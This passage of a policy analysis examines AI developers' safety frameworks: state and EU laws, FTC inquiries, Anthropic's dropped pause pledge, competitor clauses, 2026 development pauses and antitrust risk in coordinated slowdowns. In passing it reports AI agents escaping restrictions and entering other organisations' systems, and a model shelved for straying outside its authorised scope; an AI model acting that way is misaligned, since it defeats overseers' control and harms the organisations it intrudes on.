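California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits. It also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). These penalties can add up: Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh because the courts counted its misleading communications as separate violations. Still, a victory over OpenAI would not necessarily show that safety promises are enforceable, because the state could win on nuisance without proving that OpenAI broke any promise.

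Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over safety claims about ChatGPT. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Deception law fits that case better than it fits a promise about internal training runs, because the case concerns a consumer product. Someone choosing a chatbot may care whether it is safe to talk to, but most potential victims of a biological attack never bought anything from the developer.

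### The federal investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked about safety incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials, which would help it compare what the companies said with what they did. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on 4 November that the agency had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony.

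Anthropic has told prospective investors that the investigation could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models. This is some evidence that the threat matters to the company, although businesses preparing to sell shares tend to list even unlikely risks. The FTC has wide discretion over which broken promises to pursue, and its chairman helps lead the White House's AI task force, so companies may reasonably suspect that politics will affect the agency's choices.

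### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty even if it misled nobody, so enforcement depends much less on what consumers believed. The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

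New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The table compares the two laws, drawing on Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025), National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million the previous year | The same group, if their models are developed, deployed or operating in New York |
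| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Registration open; in force from 1 January 2027 |

New York has created an office called DIGIT within its financial regulator to supervise developers. Every three months, the office will receive a summary of the risks from models that companies use internally. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state's attorney general has also set up an AI enforcement unit. California wrote its law to be lighter, and no agency there has to approve a framework before it takes effect.

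Illinois's SB 315 also starts at the beginning of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar but also include independent audits of compliance. Those audits could provide the check of each commitment that the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced.

The fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example of a company that gains $10 million by skipping an outside test, a $1 million fine raises the expected loss only from $6 million to $6.3 million. The laws could have more effect by raising the chance of detection, because officials can demand documents and California protects employees who report serious dangers. If that chance rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected loss would be $10.5 million, which is more than the gain, so the company would have reason to run the test.

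Both states list subjects that a framework must cover, such as the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators, but let each company decide what to promise on each subject. A company can also amend its framework. California requires it to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after the company has adopted it. A legislature that wanted firmer promises could require companies to publish changes before adopting them.

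### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

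A developer can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, it must write a safety framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, for example, but its models were still subject to the Act.

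Signing makes a company's framework central to how the European Commission judges the company. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under the Act's timetable this power began in August 2026. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to influence whether it complies even if detection is fairly unlikely. But the fine is for breaching the Act, so a company that broke an unusually strict promise of its own could argue that it still did everything European law required.

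### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress has not passed a law overriding these state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already displaces some of them, and that the privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to displace state laws.

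The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans and a Democrat helped introduce in the House in July 2026. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports nationally. The original version would also have barred states from imposing new obligations in much the same areas. On 19 November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the negotiations.

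Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. But they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a strong federal minimum isn't assured. Companies should therefore expect the New York and Illinois laws to start on time unless a court intervenes.

The industry's case for one national rule is reasonable. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that differing definitions and duties are especially expensive for smaller businesses. That argument is weaker for these laws because they put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects even to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

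### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules, but not for writing weak ones, has a reason to write weak ones. It can also keep its stricter promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published its Frontier Governance Framework for specific legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

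A commitment in a company's voluntary framework can be left out of the legal version. OpenAI's legal document copies the highest cyber threshold from its voluntary one almost word for word. In the voluntary document, reaching that threshold triggers a halt in development, but the legal document's chapter on thresholds and mitigations contains no such instruction.

This matters because OpenAI identifies the legal document as its framework under California's law. If OpenAI ignored the halt, California would find it harder to claim that the company had violated its statutory framework. The state could still argue that OpenAI had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk, but it would not have to win that argument if OpenAI had used a single document.

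OpenAI designed the legal document to meet baseline requirements, and California doesn't require a promise to halt training, so the separation doesn't prove that OpenAI feared liability. The law also seems to have broadened OpenAI's commitments in some respects. The legal document uses a much lower threshold for severe harm and covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially.

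It is hard to tell from the timing of other changes whether SB 53 prompted them. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, mainly the behaviour of rivals. It had also narrowed its security commitment in May 2025, before California passed the law, so companies were willing to weaken their promises without the threat of a fine.

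Better evidence comes from company forecasts. In 1995, Congress gave American companies more protection from lawsuits over forward-looking statements, partly because it feared that liability was discouraging companies from making them. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that high-technology firms issued more forecasts afterwards. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies tended to provide less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

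Both results suggest that liability discourages voluntary statements. The comparison with safety frameworks is imperfect. A company can stop issuing forecasts, but a large AI developer can't stop publishing a framework, so it would have to respond by writing more vaguely. A legislature could limit this by requiring frameworks to include specific contents, such as the test that would block a release, and by protecting companies that miss goals they set honestly.

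A company that intends to keep its hard commitments can also put them in the legal document by adding one sentence: "The prohibitions in our voluntary safety framework form part of this framework, and we will comply with them." It could leave its optional goals in a separate roadmap. The prohibitions would then be enforceable in California, but the company would not risk a penalty each time a difficult research project ran late. Refusing to add the sentence would not prove bad faith, since a lawyer might worry about unclear wording, but the company should then be able to say which words are unclear.

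### Whether voluntary codes lead to law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary codes can cite the laws as evidence for their approach. About two years after the first framework appeared, both the European code and California's law gave such documents a central role, much as Karnofsky had hoped. Legislators already had working examples when they acted, and companies could hardly claim that writing a framework was impossible.

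A code can also influence courts before a legislature acts. The Cato Institute suggests that judges might come to treat the White House accord as an industry standard, even for companies that never signed it. But this would take years of litigation, and smaller developers would face a standard they did not help write.

Critics can reply that companies adopt codes to keep stricter laws away. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how this can work. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so a company can sometimes do just enough voluntarily that the public no longer thinks the campaign is worthwhile. In the model, the public can still be better off, because it gets some improvement without paying for the campaign. That result is less reassuring for AI, where the public may not be able to tell how much improvement it got.

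Online privacy is a discouraging precedent. In 1999 the FTC advised Congress against a general law because it thought industry self-regulation deserved more time. A year later it asked for a law, but a new chairman dropped the request, and Congress passed no general online privacy law in the years that followed. In 2003 California required websites to post privacy policies and follow them, and it later imposed a similar requirement for AI frameworks.

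The evidence for delay in AI is mixed. Fiefia's Utah bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans, died in February 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That was seven months before the White House accord, so the accord can't have caused the opposition. The administration already disliked state regulation and may have found a voluntary agreement a convenient alternative.

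Codes seem to have had a clearer effect on what the laws contain. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly over concerns that it would hold back innovation. Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* describes how the narrower SB 53 eased the industry's concerns. In New York, the RAISE bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final version follows California's approach and has fines a tenth as large.

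Lobbying and competition between states could explain much of this, so voluntary codes don't deserve all the blame. But requiring a published framework was an easy compromise because companies already had one. The codes therefore probably helped bring about disclosure laws sooner, but also made it easier for governors to stop there. A company that wants its code to lead to stricter law can reduce this problem by naming the prohibitions it wants legislators to impose on everyone, including itself.

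## What to do when keeping the promise stops paying

A law can punish a company for breaking its own safety framework, but it usually leaves the company free to weaken the framework first. The temptation to do so is greatest when a hard commitment becomes much harder to keep than it was to make, for example because a model has reached a capability threshold while a rival is only a few weeks behind. The company can then comply and accept the disadvantage, invoke an escape clause, revise the rule, decide that the model hasn't reached the threshold after all, or ask its rivals to accept the same restriction.

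It is hard for outsiders to see when a company is keeping its commitments. If a company holds back a dangerous model, the public sees only that no product has appeared, so a company that wants credit has to say which rule stopped it. Setting a commitment aside can be easier to see. An escape clause lets a company do this in stated circumstances, and a well-drafted one requires the company to announce it. Readers can also find revisions by comparing the two versions of a framework, though a company can hide an important deletion among many minor clarifications.

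A company can strain the meaning of a trigger to avoid acting on it and leave almost no public evidence. The framework stays the same, the company reports no breach, and the evidence that would settle the matter is on its own servers. Joint action through a law or treaty is public, but private talks between competitors can look like a cartel even if their purpose is safety.

A company that is unwilling to comply should therefore prefer an escape clause, which keeps the rule in place and makes the departure from it public. Unfortunately, a strained reading of the rule attracts the least criticism, so companies have an incentive to choose the option that outsiders are least able to detect.

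### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. By May 2025 the commitment was explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

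The old policy had escape clauses. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under a broader footnote in later versions, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic used neither provision, and in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the general promise.

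Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives several reasons. One is the pressure described earlier to find that models hadn't crossed the higher thresholds.

Karnofsky also thinks a company can go a long time without being able to show that its models are either safe or dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons advice was low. More than nine months later, despite work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that pauses in this "grey zone" to persuade nobody. Officials would think it was raising a false alarm, and they might take the next warning less seriously.

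This problem also undermines the usual theory of escape clauses. When METR introduced policies of this kind in 2023, it suggested that a company could carry on if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the company had tried every other way to prevent them. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who collaborated on the proposal, now thinks it assumed too clear a line between safe and dangerous. He fears that a company would invoke the clause and nobody would react, which would teach other companies that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. That is partly why he wanted to revise Anthropic's policy early instead of waiting until the company needed the exception.

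Karnofsky also believes that if one company paused alone, some companies not far behind the leaders would see an opportunity, and the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. The company that paused might also lose influence over regulation if it fell behind, because an offer to stop racing is most credible from the leader. He doesn't rule out pausing alone in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can describe them precisely enough to commit to a pause, since so much would depend on the political climate and on what evidence of danger the company could produce.

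### What the critics reply

According to Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. This loss of trust is serious, and it will also make it harder for a more reliable company to convince people if it makes a similar promise next year.

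Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, and that he spent a year pushing this revision through. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. The old text gives both sides some support. Its footnote showed that rivals' behaviour could matter, but it applied once a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without proper safeguards. Anthropic removed the promise in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the situation the company fears, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen".

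Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, considers the dropped promise alongside Anthropic's other decisions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his list, which includes $500 billion of deals for computing power, massive spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a separate legal framework with no binding provisions on internal use. If Calvin is right, Anthropic is helping to set the pace that it says it can't escape alone, as well as keeping up with reckless rivals.

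Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company something, including its support for California's SB 53, a delay to its Mythos model and the dispute with the Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these costs were substantial. The decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes sacrifice money for safety, but outsiders can infer little from them about when it will do so next, which the old promise was supposed to make predictable.

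Karnofsky's argument about testing also leaves out an option. If staff are under pressure to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, the company can reduce the penalty for finding that it has, as Anthropic did, or give the decision to an outside evaluator who would lose nothing from a pause. The second option would have protected the tests without dropping the promise, although it would have done nothing about rivals or the grey zone.

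The argument about rivals is harder to answer, because the models of AI races described earlier also suggest that one company achieves fairly little by slowing down alone. But the argument applies mainly to an open-ended pause that could last for years, and is much weaker against a promise to delay for a few weeks.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Karnofsky claims that a company will assess its models more honestly if a bad result has milder consequences. An early test of this claim came in November 2026 and concerned the automated research threshold, which Anthropic meets if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

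Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

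METR's Ajeya Cotra disagreed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. He also cites METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The range was too wide to show whether the true figure was above or below two. If a factor of two had triggered an automatic pause, Anthropic could have cited the 1.97 figure and continued without lying. A rule that treats a threshold as crossed unless the company can rule it out would have prevented that, but it would also have forced a pause if the true figure was 1.3.

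On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had determined it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Eight days earlier, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a document dated 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The 9 and 10 November statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic didn't specify in the prospectus which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

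Anthropic's experience under its new policy gives Karnofsky's argument some support. He says the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed the equivalent line. Under the new policy, Anthropic made a similar declaration and mainly had to do the security, monitoring and reporting work it had already planned.

But an admission that does a company little harm is weaker evidence of honesty. Anthropic was also under pressure to make this one, because METR had published its doubts five days earlier and American law penalises companies that leave important facts out of a prospectus. A prospectus is also an odd place to tell the public that AI may be about to double the pace of its own development. A framework should require a company to publish a finding like this prominently within a few days, with the evidence for it.

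The rule may soon change again. Anthropic is considering an update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, set out in an appendix on competitors. Both involve "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated research threshold. Anthropic also promises to try to match rivals' better safeguards, but this doesn't require any delay. OpenAI and Google DeepMind address competitors differently in their frameworks. The table compares Anthropic's current text with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's February 2025 version.

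| Clause | When it applies | What the company does | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delays as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead | Rarely, since this depends on rivals' unreleased models |
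| Anthropic, safe competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | Matches or exceeds their protection, and delays until it can | Only if every such competitor publishes good evidence |
| Anthropic, general upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Sometimes, though the cost is private |
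| OpenAI, adjusted requirements | It rigorously confirms that a rival has built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and it stays more protective than the rival | Yes, because it must announce the change, but its evidence may be private |
| Google DeepMind, adoption by others | Other organisations don't adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own | No, because the wording includes no test and no duty to announce |

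OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments differ most importantly in what they require when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep meeting its requirements until it confirms that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

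Anthropic's two delay clauses also leave out the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two rivals are each a month behind, one with excellent safeguards and the other with almost none. The first clause doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second doesn't apply because one rival can't make a strong argument for safety. Without a clear lead, a single careless or secretive rival is enough to remove every firm duty to delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the clauses don't cover, but that leaves the decision entirely to its leaders.

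The clause on safe competitors would work better if other companies adopted it, but even then it might achieve nothing. If three companies each promise to be careful once the other two are, they keep their promises whether all three are careful or all three are reckless. This is the assurance problem from the game models, and some company has to be careful first. Anthropic's other recommendations and its public reports may encourage rivals to do so, but no clause requires any company to.

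OpenAI's clause is therefore the better model for a hard commitment. Its main weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has confirmed the rival's behaviour and whether the overall risk would rise. An outside evaluator could make both judgements. METR already has access to Anthropic and OpenAI, so if both companies agreed, it could certify whether a competitor clause applied without revealing one company's secrets to the other. Anthropic could use the same arrangement to strengthen its own clauses. It could also publish in each risk report which of the three scenarios it thinks it is in and why, so that outsiders would at least know when it believed it had a duty to delay.

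Any exception a company makes under an escape clause should expire. A rival's recklessness may justify weaker safeguards at the time, but the company shouldn't still be relying on it two years later. If the exception lapsed after 90 days unless an evaluator renewed it, the company would return to the original rule by default.

### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed important work between July and November 2026. Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions or got into other organisations' systems. For each decision, the table gives the published rule that came closest to requiring it.

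| What the company held back | Closest published rule | Did the rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 7 August: work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Halt development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Arguably, and on a strict reading it required more |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August: two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for deployment, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The same halt | Unclear |
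| Anthropic, announced 31 August: outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | None specific to this case | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, late September: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, apart from work it exempted | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Possibly in part |
| OpenAI, late September: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Possibly, but leaders judge what is sufficient |
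| Anthropic, announced 30 November: training of its next model | Delay if it has a clear lead | Probably not |

OpenAI's Critical designation is the best example of a written rule having some influence. The rule left it unclear how much work on Astra OpenAI had to stop, but it gave outsiders a specific reason to ask, which a general promise to act responsibly would not have done.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra depended more on judgement. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On a cautious reading, the framework already forbade releasing such a model, but OpenAI's leaders could have added another monitoring system and declared the risk sufficiently minimised, and outsiders would have struggled to prove them wrong. They deserve some credit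 for not doing so, but we can learn little from the case about what the rule would have achieved under different leaders.

Reports differ on what Anthropic held back in November. Eadicicco describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* also specifies pre-training. The difference matters because a delay in training is much harder to verify than a delay in release.

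Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve its alignment work and the protection of its model weights before training the next generation of models. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and reported finding and fixing over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are substantial steps, but Anthropic's leaders chose both the new standard and when to apply it. The company also decides when the delay ends, and may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece.

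The clause on being in the lead would have required the delay only if Anthropic had met the automated research threshold and there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic had declared three weeks earlier that it had met the threshold, but Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which suggests that the second condition was not met.

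In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would significantly slow down alone because of a policy like Anthropic's. Two companies have since slowed down without waiting for an industry agreement, but their policies don't seem to have been the main reason, so his prediction has held up in a literal sense.

His prediction about the consequences has been less accurate so far. He expected that, in the political climate of February, pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money. The company's shares rose 8% when it announced its November delay, according to a Financial Times figure that HuffPost Greece cites. A single day's trading is weak evidence, and the public was much more alarmed by then. The six-week delay was clearly not ruinous, but it was far shorter than the pause of possibly several years that worried him.

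Leaders' stated intentions haven't been a reliable guide either. On 28 October, Mowshowitz (2026) took the prospectus discussed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* to mean that the company would not slow frontier development on its own, beyond accepting embedded evaluators. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. The delay was a welcome surprise, but the company could resume just as unexpectedly.

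A company can make its next pause more predictable by writing down what it has just done. Anthropic could add a rule such as this one:

> If we determine that we have met the automated research threshold, we will not begin pre-training a more capable model until at least six weeks have passed and an outside evaluator has published an assessment of our security and alignment work.

Anthropic would find it hard to call this pause too burdensome, since it has just accepted a delay of the same length. Rivals would gain weeks and would know in advance that the pause was temporary. The rule wouldn't guarantee safety, because Anthropic could still begin even if the evaluator published a damning assessment. A stricter version would require the evaluator's approval, but that would again allow an open-ended pause and revive Karnofsky's objection.

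### Slowing down together

If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead, so it can't do this often on its own. If all the leading companies delayed together, none would lose its place. Staff at several companies made this point in a July 2026 statement. They described intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

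On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

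The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company deciding to do so on its own. American law makes the same distinction. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that delays its own model has made no agreement with a competitor, but an agreement between companies to delay their models could count as a restriction on output, much like an agreement between manufacturers to make fewer cars.

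A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that had barred engineers from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because a defendant can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar claim. They might do better by defending a common safety standard, since courts often accept standards that improve a product, even if meeting them takes time.

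The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement existed. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and courts generally require more than evidence that rivals behaved alike. The public responses that Huamani describes seem to contain no dates, limits or mutual obligations. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, and company lawyers may advise executives not to discuss the pace of development while the case is open.

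Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government could help by mediating these talks or issuing a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but didn't think the companies had to wait for an exemption or a law to start work.

Antitrust law already allows companies to adopt similar safeguards independently, share safety research and campaign together for legislation. The courts protect joint campaigning even if the resulting law would reduce competition. Companies need more protection if they want to agree on when to stop training or how long to wait. It wouldn't be enough for the Justice Department to state in a letter that it doesn't intend to sue, because private plaintiffs still could. Congress could pass an exemption. The president could also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense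 Production Act, which gives participants a defence in antitrust cases, but he would have to find a threat to national defence.

President Trump showed little interest in a slowdown at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He later signed an accord with six companies, but its terms don't include a slowdown.

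A public promise that depends on competitors might achieve some of the same benefits with less legal risk. For example, a company could announce that it will delay its next training run by six weeks if an independent evaluator confirms that three named rivals are doing the same. If companies made such promises independently, they could slow down together without negotiating. The legal risk would increase if executives had discussed the wording beforehand, because a plaintiff could then describe the promises as a single agreement. Regulators might also see a conditional offer as an invitation to collude, so a company would still want legal advice before publishing one.

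Legislation would be safer, since a company that delays a model to comply with the law hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. According to Mathur, Amodei proposed in his November essay that regulators be able to block the training, internal use or release of models with unacceptable risks, and that the law include ways to control the pace of development. Such a law would also bind companies that refuse to join voluntary arrangements.

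An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a joint six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. American companies could therefore take several short delays together and still be ahead, but a pause lasting years would have to include China. Chinese state media have shown little enthusiasm so far. They accused Amodei of trying to hold China back, and China Daily compared the proposal to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

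## Judging whether a framework is strict and whether it is kept

Anthropic's safety framework scored 34% in a December 2025 assessment of its text. The company scored 80% in a study of whether it had kept an older set of promises, and in July 2026 it got a C-plus for its safety practices as a whole. These results are compatible because the assessors measured different things. To judge whether a framework is strict and whether the company keeps it, a reader needs to know four separate things: how firm the wording is, whether outsiders could see a breach, whether the company kept its promises, and how much those promises required.

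### Asking the four questions

An assessor should start with a dated copy of the framework that was in force when the company acted, split it into individual promises, and mark each as a hard commitment or an optional goal.

To judge the wording, the assessor looks for the parts of a complete prohibition, such as a trigger and a named decision-maker. A quick test is to give two people the clause and an invented case, and ask each separately whether the company has broken its promise. If they disagree, the wording is loose, however strict it sounds. The test works best before anyone involved knows what the company did, because people read a clause less neutrally once they know whom it would embarrass.

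To judge how visible a breach would be, the assessor imagines one and lists who would know about it after a week and after a year. For a forbidden training run, the list might contain only a few dozen employees.

The question of whether the company kept its promise has four possible answers: kept, broken, could not check, and not yet tested. "Not yet tested" is easy to forget, but it is the right answer for a promise to halt at a threshold that none of the company's models has come near.

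The depth of a promise, or how much it required of the company, is the hardest to estimate. The assessor can look at the company's practice and budget before it made the promise, and at similar companies that never made one. The evidence will usually support only a rough grade, such as "little" or "a lot".

### Why one score hides the answer

Suppose framework A contains ten promises that each require one week of work the company would not otherwise have done, and framework B contains ten that each require five weeks. The company with framework A keeps all ten of its promises, and the company with framework B keeps six.

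| Question | Framework A | Framework B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| How firm is the wording? | Ten firm clauses | Ten firm clauses | Neither |
| Could outsiders see a breach? | For all ten | For five | A |
| Did the company keep its promises? | Ten of ten | Six of ten | A |
| How much did each promise ask? | One week | Five weeks | B |

If a broken promise produces no work, framework A led to 10 weeks of extra safety work and framework B to 30. Someone who cares about the total should therefore prefer B, but someone who has to rely on particular promises should prefer A. If they depend on three of B's promises picked at random, the chance that the company kept all three is only one in six.

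An assessor who wants a single score has to decide how much each answer counts. Suppose A gets 100 for compliance and 20 for depth, while B gets 60 and 100. With equal weights, B wins by 80 to 60. If compliance counts for three quarters of the score, A wins by 80 to 70. The ranking flips once compliance counts for more than two thirds, and the assessor can't determine the right weight from the evidence.

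The total also doesn't show which four promises the second company broke. If all four were optional goals, the company kept its framework, but if one was a prohibition on publishing dangerous model weights, keeping the other six promises doesn't make up for breaking that one.

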